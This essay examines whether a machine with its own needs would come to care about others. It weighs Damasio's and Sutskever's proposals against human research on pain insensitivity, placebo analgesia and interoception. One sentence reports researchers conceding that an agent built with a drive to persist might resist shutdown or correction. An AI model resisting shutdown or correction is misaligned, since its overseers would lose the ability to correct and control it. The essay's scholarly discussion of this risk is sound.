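# Does human empathy support the claim that a vulnerable machine would care about us?

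## The claim that a vulnerable agent will care about others

Empathy is a family of capacities for sharing, understanding or responding to another creature's state. Philosophers have long connected it with the fact that people's bodies can go hungry, freeze or break, and in recent years some neuroscientists and AI researchers have extended the connection to machines. They argue that an artificial agent with needs of its own would have a basis for caring about what happens to others, and that present AI systems lack this basis. They offer the idea as a contribution to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values.

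In its simplest form, the shared-vulnerability claim holds that an agent whose own needs can go unmet will therefore care about others who have needs. An agent is vulnerable if it has internal states that must stay within limits and can be damaged, so that it can fare well or badly. A living body keeps many such states, including temperature and energy, within the range it needs to survive, a process physiologists call homeostasis.

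Research on vulnerable machines has barely started, so most of the evidence for or against the claim comes from studies of people. People differ in how exposed they are to harm, how well they sense their own bodies, how they grew up and how much they resemble the person who is suffering. If vulnerability produces care, some of these differences should affect whom they help.

### Older roots

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defined pity as pain at the sight of undeserved harm of a kind that one might expect to befall oneself or someone close. He added that people feel little pity if they think themselves supremely fortunate, because they expect no harm, or if misfortune has utterly ruined them, because they think they have nothing left to fear. So pity, as he understood it, depends on expecting harm and not just on being vulnerable to it.

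Rousseau made a similar point in *Emile* (1762). Kings have no pity for their subjects, he wrote, because they count on never being ordinary men. A king's body is as vulnerable to illness and death as a peasant's, but he does not think the peasant's troubles could become his.

In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum concluded that the belief that one's own possibilities are similar to the sufferer's greatly helps human beings care about the welfare of strangers, but that compassion does not strictly require it. For example, a god who could not suffer might still feel compassion for mortals.

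### The proposal for machines

The modern version of the claim comes largely from Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California (USC), and his collaborators. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) noted that the usual definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals, leaves open whose goals they are. They proposed machines that have a goal of their own, self-preservation, and pursue it through something like homeostasis. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, such a robot's body would be made of soft material full of sensors, so that it could detect a cut through its "skin" and start repairing it. Signals about the state of its body would play the role that feelings play in animals.

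Man and Damasio thought a vulnerable robot would be safe "provided" it also had empathy, and they gave it two rules: feel good, and feel empathy. Their wording leaves some doubt about what the second rule requires. In one passage that Science News quotes, the robot must be able to "know about the feelings of others", which a skilled swindler can also do. In another, ethical behaviour would follow from "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others". This condition is much stronger, because the robot would then register another's pain as bad for itself.

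Later work adopted the stronger condition that a machine must be vulnerable and also share the feelings of others. *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023; longer preprint 2022), written by ten researchers including Man and Damasio, argues that most attempts at artificial empathy teach machines to recognise emotions and respond suitably, but leave out feeling. It compares such a machine to a sociopath, who reads people well and does not mind hurting them. Crable's article for USC, *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

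The comparison with sociopaths somewhat weakens the claim it is meant to support. Crable notes that human sociopaths at least fear consequences for themselves, whereas an AI fears nothing. But that means sociopaths know they are vulnerable and still show little concern for others, so the lack of a body that can be harmed can't explain their indifference. The AI design in the same account also raises doubt. Programmers would give the AI internal variables that represent its "health", and undesired actions would upset their balance while good actions steadied it. If the programmers choose which actions upset the balance, vulnerability gives the machine a motive to act, but its regard for others comes from the programmers' choice.

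In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), again including Damasio, tried to do without that outside intervention. An agent in their model has sensors, actuators and a policy (the rule that turns observations into actions), and its surroundings can damage all of these. A terminal state, the model's equivalent of death, is one from which the agent can reach no other state. An agent is vulnerable to the extent that changes to its parts make a terminal state more likely. It can help itself avoid terminal states for a long time by maximising its empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much its actions can influence the future. In a world without chance, an agent able to bring about eight distinguishable futures has an empowerment of three bits, since log₂ 8 = 3. A dead agent has zero empowerment because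 all its actions lead to the same state.

The argument then extends to other agents in two ways. First, others can widen or narrow the futures open to an agent, so an agent that depends on them over a long period has reason to keep them alive and able to act. Second, an agent that is part of its own environment and has imperfect control even over its own body cannot draw a sharp line between itself and everything else. It may then come to protect things that reliably coordinate with it, including other agents.

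Dependence explains cooperation well enough, since an agent has reason to protect others for as long as it needs them. A farmer has the same kind of reason to look after a tractor. Christov-Moore and colleagues write that others' welfare becomes "instrumentally and potentially constitutively relevant" to the agent. The difference between usefulness and care lies almost entirely in the constitutive part, which they present only as a possibility. The blurring of the self would give something closer to care, but it extends to those who are reliable and well coordinated with the agent, and people in need are often neither. They also concede that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous.

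Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, has made a related claim on different grounds. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he proposed that AI companies aim to build an AI that cares about sentient life, meaning all beings that can feel. He said there is a case that this would be easier to build than an AI that cares only about humans, because the AI itself would be sentient. He pointed to mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same, and to human empathy for animals. He suggested that this empathy arises because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which is the most efficient way to do it.

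The process Sutskever describes is self-simulation, in which an agent understands another's state by running it on the processes that produce its own. This is a plausible account of understanding, but such understanding may not produce concern, since a torturer may also draw on his own experience of pain to know what will hurt. Sutskever was guarded. He allowed that one might think human empathy for animals is not big enough, and he later said of an AI that cares for sentient life that "this needs to be achieved". He also called it a mystery how evolution gave people social desires such as the wish for good standing, so by his own account efficient modelling does not explain every social motive. When Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, with humans a very small fraction, Sutskever agreed that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. His argument,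 too, starts from sentience, and it supports the shared-vulnerability claim only if a sentient machine could also fare well or badly.

In 2026, Damasio is more cautious about machines than the early proposal might suggest. His new book, *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness*, is about how consciousness arises. In *'I feel, therefore I am'*, the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2026) summarises its argument that a system without a metabolism has nothing to protect, and therefore has no stakes, feeling or consciousness. Damasio calls the prospect of machines with real vulnerability "enticing" and says that research on them is in its infancy. Eagleman finds the case for the body's role in human consciousness strong. He is less sure that feeling explains why there is any experience at all, and suspects that the word "feeling" may only give the puzzle a new name.

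In an interview with Nautilus, *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio said that an AI with a body could become conscious, though not in the way people are. He said that someone can unplug a robot or take an axe to it, but it has no birth, growth, adult life and decline. If he is right, a vulnerable machine might feel, but that doesn't show it would feel anything for others. The difference he describes makes this harder to judge, because a robot's vulnerability would have less in common with a person's than the word suggests.

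### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that vulnerability matters for care can mean quite different things by it, and evidence against one meaning may leave another untouched.

The necessity version of the claim is that an agent without needs of its own cannot care about anyone. The 2023 paper makes this claim, and *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) makes a related one. It argues that a lasting ethical system requires genuine empathy, and that an AI's display of empathy is a simulation without feeling. A single agent that cared without being vulnerable would refute the necessity version. People can lack a particular kind of vulnerability, such as pain, but nobody lacks every kind, so human evidence can weaken this version but cannot refute it.

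In one version of the claim, vulnerability is sufficient for care, so any agent with needs will come to care about others. Evidence of vulnerable people who do not care about others would be enough to refute this version. It would also matter most to an engineer, because if it were true, nobody would have to build care in. Its proponents rarely assert it outright. Man and Damasio also required a link to others' feelings, and Christov-Moore and colleagues wrote in 2025 of "a pathway to other-care". They also cited simulations as support, but in the simulations Yoshida and Man ran for *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), agents helped each other only when the design tied one agent's internal state to its partner's.

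A modest version of the claim is that vulnerability makes care more likely, or easier to learn, alongside other causes such as upbringing or affection. Nussbaum's view is of this kind, and so, roughly, is Sutskever's "easier to build". This version is hard to refute, but it also gives us less reason to expect a vulnerable agent to care. It isn't very useful without some idea of how much vulnerability helps and what else is needed.

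### The six steps

The sufficiency version relies on a chain of steps to get from having needs to caring about others. Suppose a woman is waiting for a late bus on a freezing night, next to a man shivering in a thin shirt.

1. *The agent has needs and registers how well it is meeting them.* The woman's body has to stay warm, and she notices that her hands are going numb.
2. *It reads others' states through its own.* She sees the man shiver and grasps what it is like for him, because she knows cold from the inside.
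3. *Another's distress then makes it feel worse.* She was tolerably comfortable before she looked at him, and now she is not.
4. *It helps instead of withdrawing.* She could move to the far end of the shelter and look at her phone. She asks him whether he is all right.
5. *It helps even when that costs something it needs.* She gives him her coat, and is colder for the rest of the wait.
6. *It does so for beings unlike itself.* She would have done the same for a man wearing the colours of a team she detests, or for a stray dog.

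The early steps are fairly intuitive. Step 4 is more doubtful, because a person can end a bad feeling in more than one way, and walking away is often the easiest. At step 5, the need that let her understand the man also gives her a reason to keep the coat, so vulnerability both encourages and discourages helping. And if understanding depends on likeness, as in step 2, one would expect it to weaken as likeness fades, which counts against step 6.

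A person might also reach step 5 without steps 2 and 3, out of principle or habit, or because she promised someone. Such people are evidence against the necessity version, at least as far as sharing feelings goes, but not against the idea that vulnerability helps.

Engineers can bypass the middle steps of the chain through homeostatic coupling, which means building an agent so that a partner's unmet need counts, with some weight, as its own. Step 3 then holds by design for the partners the engineers had in mind.

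### What a bystander may feel

People use "empathy" for several states that can occur without one another, and much of the argument depends on distinguishing them. The same bus stop example illustrates how they differ.

Affective sharing is feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it. For example, a boy beside a shivering man might start to feel chilled and low without knowing why or giving the man any thought. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels or thinks, without necessarily feeling it or caring about it. For example, a thief might see that the man's fingers are too numb to hold on to his bag, and steal the bag.

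Personal distress is one's own discomfort at another's suffering, and either helping or leaving can end it. A commuter who can't bear the sight of a man shivering at a bus stop walks to the next stop and feels better, because he was upset by his own alarm rather than by the man being cold. Empathic concern, which many writers call compassion or sympathy, is a feeling directed at another in need that includes a wish for their good. A nurse on her way home, warm and calm herself, looks at the same man tenderly and hopes that someone will take him in, but she boards her bus without helping him.

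Care is a lasting disposition to give weight to another's welfare for its own sake, and it shows in behaviour that involves some sacrifice. A volunteer at a night shelter may be too tired to feel much, but she misses the last bus to walk a man indoors, as she has done for others on many nights. She needs to know that he is cold, so care always requires some cognitive empathy, but at a given moment it can be present without the other forms of empathy.

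Prosocial behaviour is a broader term that covers any action that benefits another, whatever the motive. A man who gives someone his scarf because his employer is watching has behaved prosocially.

### How researchers measure empathy and care

Questionnaires are the cheapest and most common way to measure empathy. The best known is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which the psychologist Mark Davis published in the early 1980s. People rate how well each of 28 statements describes them, on four scales: perspective taking, which is close to cognitive empathy; fantasy, the habit of imagining oneself into the lives of fictional characters; empathic concern; and personal distress. None of the scales isolates affective sharing. The answers also reflect what people believe about themselves, or would like others to believe, and someone who reads their own feelings badly may also report them badly.

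Brain scans let researchers study empathy without asking people to describe themselves. In a typical study, a scanner tracks blood oxygen in volunteers' brains while they receive a mildly painful stimulus, and then while they see another person receive one. Researchers look for regions that respond to both, usually the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, and interpret the overlap as a sign that the volunteers share the other person's pain.

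This brain activity is not enough to show care. The same regions also respond to events that have nothing to do with anyone's suffering, so activity there does not establish which feeling a person has or whether it concerns the other person. Even a perfect measure of shared pain would support the argument only as far as step 3. The woman who gives away her coat and the commuter who walks to the next stop might look much the same in the scanner, because they differ in what they do next. A volunteer in the scanner only has to lie still and watch, which requires no sacrifice.

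Help that requires a sacrifice comes closest to the definition of care. Experimenters give people money they may keep or donate, or let them take unpleasant electric shocks in a stranger's place. Examples outside the laboratory include blood donation, rescues and organ donation. The motive is hard to establish, because people also give to look good, avoid blame or relieve their own discomfort. Studies can reduce this problem by making the choice anonymous and giving people an easy way to leave, so that those who only want to feel better can leave instead of helping. A single act is still weak evidence of a lasting disposition, and very few studies follow the same people for years. Evidence from all three instruments is worth more than evidence from any one. When they disagree, what people gave up should weigh more than what they said or how active their insula was.

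### How the human cases bear on the chain

Ten kinds of human case challenge different steps of the argument. Some involve terms from psychology. Interoception is the sensing of one's own body, such as heartbeat, hunger or breath, and alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. Psychopathy is a pattern of low guilt, low concern for others and antisocial conduct. In-group bias is stronger empathy or help for one's own group than for outsiders.

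| Human case | Steps under test | What one would expect if the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| People who cannot feel pain, or feel it less | 1 and 2 | They understand and share others' pain less |
| People with poor interoception or alexithymia | 1 and 2 | They share others' feelings less |
| People with psychopathy, and people who give a kidney to a stranger | 3 and 5 | The two groups differ in how strongly another's distress affects them |
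| Witnesses who can help or leave | 4 | Sharing distress leads to help even when leaving is easy |
| People who have suffered | 2 to 5 | They help more than people whom life has spared |
| People who are hungry, stressed or short of resources | 5 | They still help when their own needs press |
| People with power or wealth | 1 and 2 | They feel less exposed, and care less |
| Children with and without steady care | 3 and 4 | Concern develops in both, since both have needs |
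| Members of rival groups | 6 | In-group bias is small, since outsiders have the same needs |
| Animals of other species | 6 | Care extends to any creature that can suffer |

The expectations are not equally firm, and hunger is the awkward case. Vulnerability might make hungry people share most readily because they understand hunger best, or it might make them share less because their own need is too pressing. Evidence about hungry people supports the claim only if its proponents specify beforehand which effect they expect to be stronger.

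Children are a better test of this claim because every infant is about as vulnerable as a human can be, whether or not anyone looks after it. If only those who receive steady care develop concern for others, then vulnerability is not enough to produce it.

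## People who cannot feel pain, or feel it less

At step 2 of the chain, the woman at the bus stop understands the shivering man because she has been cold herself. If understanding works that way, someone who had never been cold should understand him less well and care less about him. Everyone has been cold, but a few people have never felt physical pain, and researchers have asked them how they judge other people's injuries. Other researchers have dulled healthy people's pain for an hour or two to see whether their empathy changes.

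Both kinds of study test what neuroscientists call the shared representations account, which applies the idea of self-simulation to pain. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, describe it as the idea that sharing another person's pain uses brain functions that are also active when we feel our own. Most of its support comes from the overlap between responses to one's own pain and to observed pain in the anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex.

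Pain has a sensory side (where it hurts and how strongly) and an affective side (how unpleasant it is and how much the person wants it to stop). The theory could be true of only one. The overlap in brain scans appears most reliably in regions that process the affective side, and researchers still disagree about whether it also appears in those that process the sensory side.

### Born without pain

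People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, never feel pain from injuries. It has several causes. In some patients, an inherited disorder affects the thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals. *Abstractions* (*Nature*, 2006) reports that the geneticist Geoffrey Woods and his team traced the condition in six people from northern Pakistan to mutations in a single gene, SCN9A. Patients think normally and can feel a light touch, though some cannot tell hot from cold.

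A person who can't feel a broken bone or a burn has trouble avoiding harm, as Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* points out, and some patients injure themselves badly as children. They are no less vulnerable than anyone else, because fire still damages their skin even though they can't feel it.

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared twelve such patients with a larger group of healthy people. According to Neurocritic (2006), in *Misery and Empathy*, the researchers first tested how complete the insensitivity was by pricking, pinching and pressing the patients' limbs and faces and applying temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius, and no patient grimaced or pulled away.

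The patients then read about events such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt someone else. Their ratings matched those of the healthy group. They also recognised pain in facial expressions about as readily as healthy people did.

The patients did worse with video clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder falling on his back or a gymnast dropping from a horizontal bar. The clips didn't show the injured person's face or include a cry. The patients rated the pain lower than the healthy group did, disagreed more with one another and had weaker unpleasant reactions.

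This pattern makes sense if people have several ways to learn that something hurts. Anyone can learn from conversation that dental work is painful, and a contorted face is informative even to someone who has never grimaced in pain. A silent fall provides much less information. Healthy viewers can remember how it hurt to hit the ground, but the patients have no such memories.

The patients' ratings also depended on their emotional empathy, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire about how readily a person feels what others feel. Patients with higher scores saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents, but healthy participants' ratings did not vary with their scores. The two groups reported similar levels of empathy overall. Danziger and his colleagues concluded that a person does not need a normal experience of pain to recognise others' pain and feel empathy for it. They added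 that an observer without that experience may greatly underestimate the pain when emotional cues are missing, unless the observer is empathic enough to compensate.

A study of only twelve patients can miss a moderate difference between groups, so finding no difference on the faces and the questionnaire means only that any deficit was too small to detect. The lower ratings for accidents are better evidence, because they appeared despite the small sample.

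Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron followed this up with a brain-scanning study in 2009. Thirteen patients and thirteen healthy people viewed body parts in painful situations, then facial expressions of pain, and tried to imagine how the person felt. ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009) quotes the researchers' prediction that patients would show weaker activity in the anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex, where they expected automatic resonance with others' pain to occur. The prediction failed, and Jarrett reported in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (2009) that both regions responded in people who had never felt pain.

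The patients' responses did differ from those of the healthy group in other ways. Healthy people with more activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex also showed more physical arousal, but patients showed no such link. Higher empathy scores went with stronger activity in some midline brain regions that help people take another's perspective, but only in the patients. These regions were the ventromedial prefrontal cortex for injured body parts and the posterior cingulate cortex for faces. Danziger and his colleagues inferred that patients compensate by imagining what an injury must be like for the other person, whereas healthy observers can react partly through their own bodies. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Comment peut-on comprendre une douleur que l’on a jamais éprouvée ?* adds that visual areas were less active in the patients, which it takes as another sign that they had to imagine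 an unfamiliar experience.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation among thirteen people. The scans can't show whether patients become more empathic because they are good at taking another's perspective, or whether patients who care more try harder to imagine what others feel.

### Patients hurt by a soft touch

Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety (2010), in *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, asked 24 volunteers who felt pain normally to judge the experiences of people who supposedly felt it differently. The researchers showed them photographs of needles and cotton buds touching people's hands and arms. They told the volunteers that some of these people had a rare neurological disease that made a soft touch painful and a needle feel like a soft touch. The others supposedly had tinnitus and felt both as most people do. The same photograph could therefore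 show a painful event or a harmless one, depending on which condition the person had.

In the scans of 23 volunteers, the insula and cingulate cortex responded both when the volunteers saw a needle go into an ordinary patient and when they saw a cotton bud touch someone it would hurt. Seeing a needle go into someone it supposedly didn't hurt was more demanding, because the volunteers had to set aside their own reaction to it. Regions involved in distinguishing oneself from others and in holding back a response became more active.

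So a person can share someone's pain without being sensitive to the same things. But every volunteer already knew what pain was like, and only had to connect it with a new cause. The experimenters also told them what hurt whom, whereas someone observing a creature with unfamiliar needs would have to find that out. Lamm and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons in a brain scan when they tested for differences between conditions, so some of the regions they identified may be false positives.

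Knowledge can also suppress the response in people who feel pain normally. Lamm and colleagues cite a study of doctors who practise acupuncture. When these doctors saw needles pricking body parts, their brains did not show the pain-related response seen in other people, and prefrontal regions became active instead. The doctors may have learned that these needles hurt very little, so the missing response doesn't necessarily mean they are callous.

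### Pain dulled for an hour

People who have never felt pain may have brains that developed differently, so it is hard to know what causes their responses. Researchers can avoid this problem by temporarily reducing pain in healthy people. If shared representations matter, reducing a person's own pain should also reduce their empathy.

One method is placebo analgesia, in which a sham painkiller relieves pain because the person believes it works. *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation* (Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues, 2015) compared volunteers who took a placebo pill with volunteers who took no pill. The placebo group felt less pain from electric shocks. They also rated another person's pain lower and found it less unpleasant to witness, and their left anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex were less active when the other person received the shocks.

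In a second experiment, the team also gave some of the volunteers naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors for the body's own opioids, which produce much of the placebo's relief. According to Medical Xpress (2015), these volunteers felt more pain and thought that the other person did too. Claus Lamm, who led the work, warned in the University of Vienna's *Reducing our own pain is also reducing empathy for pain in others* that empathy can go wrong because people judge others' feelings from their own perspective.

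Bownds (2015), in *Placebo analgesia reduces empathy for pain*, quotes a companion paper in which the team describes the brain processes for one's own feelings and for empathy as only "(partially) functionally equivalent". Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect*, later tested whether the placebo's effect was specific to pain. The placebo also weakened people's reactions to unpleasant touch, whether they or someone else received it, but the opioid blocker reversed only the effects on pain. People seem to share something specific to pain as well as a more general unpleasantness.

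The ratings might have a different explanation, because the volunteers believed that they had taken a strong painkiller and that the other person hadn't. *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* (Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm, 2026) acknowledges that this mismatch may have biased the volunteers' judgements or led them to answer as they thought the experimenters wanted. The naltrexone result makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but the first experiment alone can't rule it out.

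Teams in Geneva and Beijing have found related effects. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier, 2017) describes an experiment in which an anaesthetist hypnotised 20 volunteers to make the right hand less sensitive. The team discarded data from three of them. The heat needed to cause pain rose by 1.3 degrees on average, and pictures of hands undergoing painful procedures produced weaker responses in the amygdala and anterior insula than they did without hypnosis. Rare, attention-catching pictures of other body parts still produced strong responses, so the volunteers weren't simply drowsy. But their only task was to press a button whenever they saw a left hand, so we don't know whether they felt less for the people shown. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported that when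 people viewed pictures of others in pain, a placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula, which the paper classes as a sensory area.

Real painkillers may also reduce empathy. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* (Tully and Petrinovic, 2016) discusses a study by Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way, which found that paracetamol (acetaminophen) lowered empathy for others' physical pain and for their social pain, the hurt of being rejected or left out. The study came from a different laboratory and used a real drug, so it supports the Vienna findings without depending on a sham pill.

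The same three researchers later found in a double-blind experiment that 1,000 mg of paracetamol also reduced positive empathy, the sharing of other people's pleasure (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019, *A Social Analgesic?*). Paracetamol may therefore lower empathy by blunting emotion in general rather than pain specifically. That would still fit the idea that people use their own feelings to share those of others, but it would be weaker evidence on whether they need to feel pain themselves to share someone else's.

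### Does a numb hand feel less for another hand?

Hartmann and colleagues tested a more specific version of the theory. If people simulate an injury in the matching part of their own body, someone with a numb right hand should feel less empathy for an injury to another person's right hand than for one to the left. They preregistered the study, recording their predictions and main analyses before collecting any data.

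A medical student posing as a doctor rubbed a supposed anaesthetic gel on each volunteer's right hand and a "control" gel on the left. Neither gel contained an active ingredient. The experimenters then secretly weakened the shocks to the right hand to convince the volunteers that the gel worked. They excluded 20 of the 78 recruits for not responding to the placebo and 13 for other reasons, such as equipment faults. In a later test, the remaining 45 rated the pain in the right hand nearly a third lower than in the left.

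The placebo didn't reduce empathy in the way the researchers had predicted. Volunteers looked at photographs of everyday accidents to left and right hands and rated the pain and their own unpleasant feeling from 0 to 8. After subtracting the ratings for harmless pictures, average pain ratings were 5.42 for right hands and 5.38 for left hands, and unpleasantness ratings were 3.80 and 3.67. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no reduction" by about 8 to 1 for pain and 14 to 1 for unpleasantness. Sensory regions of the brain showed no reduction either, and the anterior insula was if anything more active for right hands.

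This is good evidence that people don't share another person's pain through their own matching hand, but it doesn't show that the placebo left the volunteers' empathy intact. Every volunteer received the placebo, so a drop in empathy for both hands would not show up in a comparison between hands. To check for such a drop, Hartmann and colleagues compared the volunteers with 38 people who had rated the pictures online without any placebo. The online group rated the painful pictures as more unpleasant (5.05 compared with 4.08). However, the two groups did not differ in how much pain they saw in the pictures, and the online group had worked through more pictures and more questions. The online group also found the harmless pictures more unpleasant, so it may have used the scale differently. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it deserves little weight.

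Most of these experiments measured what people felt, not what they did. Braunstein and colleagues cite an exception, a 2022 study from the same laboratory, which found that people given a placebo painkiller put less effort into reducing another person's pain. That result bears more directly on step 5 than ratings of unpleasantness do, although this study also used a sham painkiller.

### A drug with an unexpected effect

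Braunstein and colleagues gave volunteers naltrexone without telling them what it was, to separate the drug's effects from those of belief. The volunteers thought the pills would improve the brain scan. Each took naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another, at least a week apart. The researchers recruited 42 people but could analyse only 35, because the device that delivered the shocks malfunctioned for the other seven.

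In the scanner, volunteers received painful or harmless shocks and saw pictures of someone working with the experimenters, who appeared to receive shocks too. The volunteers rated their own pain, the other person's pain and how unpleasant it felt when the other person received a shock. Naltrexone blocks the body's natural pain relief, so the researchers expected all three ratings to rise.

Instead, volunteers reported *less* pain of their own. The average change was 0.43 of the standard deviation of the changes (Cohen's *d* = 0.43). They also reported less unpleasantness at the other person's pain (*d* = 0.36). Their ratings of how much pain the other person was in did not change significantly (*d* = 0.21). When volunteers put a hand in cold water, the drug had no clear effect on how soon it hurt or how long they could bear it.

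The researchers could only speculate about why naltrexone reduced pain. They note that it fairly reliably reverses pain relief once something else, such as a placebo, has activated the body's opioids. Without such a trigger, some studies find that it increases pain, some that it reduces pain and some that it makes no difference. So the result doesn't contradict the 2015 experiment, where naltrexone counteracted a placebo.

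Nobody expected the drug to reduce pain, so the volunteers' guesses and the researchers' hopes can't easily explain why the volunteers felt both less pain themselves and less discomfort at another person's pain. An exploratory analysis also suggested that the change in the volunteers' own pain accounted for the change in empathy, though the researchers advise caution about this result.

The statistical evidence is weak, however. The result for unpleasantness had a *p*-value of 0.043, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and would not have been significant after a standard correction for even two tests. The researchers made no such correction because they regarded each rating as a separate question. A technical fault made the brain scans for this task unusable. The study found no significant effect on ratings of the other person's pain, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because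 those ratings also fell slightly and the study was too small to detect a modest change.

It is also unclear how specific the effect is to pain. Braunstein and colleagues mention studies in which psilocybin, MDMA and alcohol changed the emotional side of empathy but mostly didn't change people's judgement of others' states. Many drugs may easily alter emotional reactions to others, including drugs that people don't take for pain. The researchers also caution that the earlier placebo and naltrexone studies all come from their own laboratory and are "awaiting independent replication".

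### What activity in the insula means

A common objection to the brain-scan evidence is that the insula and cingulate cortex respond to salience, which is how much something stands out. A person's own injury and someone else's are both salient, so both could activate these regions even if the observer doesn't share the other person's pain.

People with congenital insensitivity to pain provide some of the best evidence for this objection. NOI Group's *Hard to ignore* quotes a 2016 study in which Tim Salomons and colleagues applied normally painful stimuli to people with the condition. The "pain matrix", a set of brain regions that includes the insula and cingulate cortex, responded as it did in healthy people, but the patients felt no pain. Conversely, *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes someone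 with extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala who was still aware of pain as an emotional experience.

This makes Danziger's scans harder to interpret. The patients' insulas responded to other people's injuries, but the patients may only have noticed that something important was happening, without sharing anyone's distress. What they said about the clips and faces is better evidence. The objection applies less to the experiments on dulled pain that include ratings, and the Geneva team partly addressed it for hypnosis by using attention-catching pictures.

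### Whether empathy requires pain

A person's own pain may affect how strongly they empathize with others, or empathy may require it. If pain only affects the strength of empathy, people whose pain is dulled should be less upset by the pain of others, and if empathy requires pain, people who have never felt it should have no empathy for those who do.

Experiments with placebos and drugs can only test the tuning claim, because the volunteers had all felt pain before and a pill does not erase their memories of it. The claim is probably true, since results from different methods mostly agree, but the effects are often modest and much of the evidence comes from one laboratory. Seeing someone else's pain can also affect one's own. Riečanský and Lamm (2019), in *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy*, describe a study in which seeing an actor in pain made observers' own pain worse,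 especially if they had a positive attitude towards him.

The patients are evidence against the requirement claim, at least for pain, because they could recognise pain in faces and reported as much emotional empathy as other people. But a defender of step 2 can reply that the patients can still suffer from hunger, fear, loneliness or bereavement. As Jarrett notes, grief and social exclusion also activate the insula and mid-cingulate cortex, and the patients may have drawn on experiences like these to understand physical pain.

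This reply saves the theory by saying that empathy requires only some experience of faring badly, not the particular kind the other person is having. Human studies can't refute this view, for the same reason they can't refute the necessity version of the claim. The revised theory would also explain why the patients underrated the accidents. Someone who knows grief but not pain can understand that a fall is bad for the person who falls, but may have little idea how bad. Having the same need therefore seems to make empathy more accurate, even if people can empathise without it. Whether having suffered the same hardship also makes people kinder is a separate question, as is the effect of being in pain at the time.

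Danziger thinks healthy people are often in much the same position as his patients. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin that we are all more or less insensitive to others' pain, particularly when there is no visible injury or pained expression. A doctor treating someone with chronic pain may have felt plenty of pain herself and still have to imagine what her patient is going through. Danziger said that denying the pain is far more comfortable for the observer.

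## People who read their own bodies poorly

Some people who feel pain normally still read their own bodies poorly. Two men may need food equally, but one notices his hunger at once and the other only after snapping at a colleague. If people understand others through their own bodily states, as step 2 of the chain assumes, the first man should find it easier to understand a hungry stranger.

Some researchers have tested this by measuring interoception, usually by asking people to sense their own heartbeat. Others have studied alexithymia, in which people have trouble working out what they feel.

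### Counting heartbeats

In the heartbeat counting task, volunteers sit quietly and count their heartbeats without taking their pulse, while a sensor records the true number. Ainley, Maister and Tsakiris (2015), in *Heartfelt empathy?*, used intervals of 25, 35 and 45 seconds and averaged the accuracy over all three:

accuracy = ⅓ × Σ (1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| ÷ recorded beats)

Suppose a woman's heart beats 72 times a minute, and the sensor records 30, 42 and 54 beats over three intervals. She counts 24, 21 and 27. She scores 0.80 on the first interval (1 − 6/30) and 0.50 on each of the other two (1 − 21/42 and 1 − 27/54). Her accuracy is the average of the three scores, 0.60, which is a little below the averages in Ainley and colleagues' four experiments, which ranged from 0.61 to 0.71.

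The score depends on the formula. *Impaired Interoceptive Accuracy in Semantic Variant Primary Progressive Aphasia* (2017) divides the error by the average of the recorded and counted beats, which would give the same woman a score of only 0.48.

Accuracy in counting heartbeats differs from confidence in the count and from interoceptive sensibility, which is how much attention people say they pay to their bodies. An anxious man may listen to his heart all day, feel sure of what he notices and still miscount. *Altered Interoceptive Perception and the Effects of Interoceptive Analgesia* (2020) measured all three separately in people with chronic pain. *The association between interoception and psychopathic traits* (2026) notes that test scores and self-reports often diverge and relate differently to emotion. A finding about one measure may therefore not hold for the others.

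### Whether good counters empathise more

Grynberg and Pollatos (2015) found some support for the idea. According to Ainley and colleagues, people in that study who perceived their heartbeats well gave higher ratings of the pain in pictures of painful situations and felt more compassion for the people shown. They also felt more aroused but did not report more personal distress.

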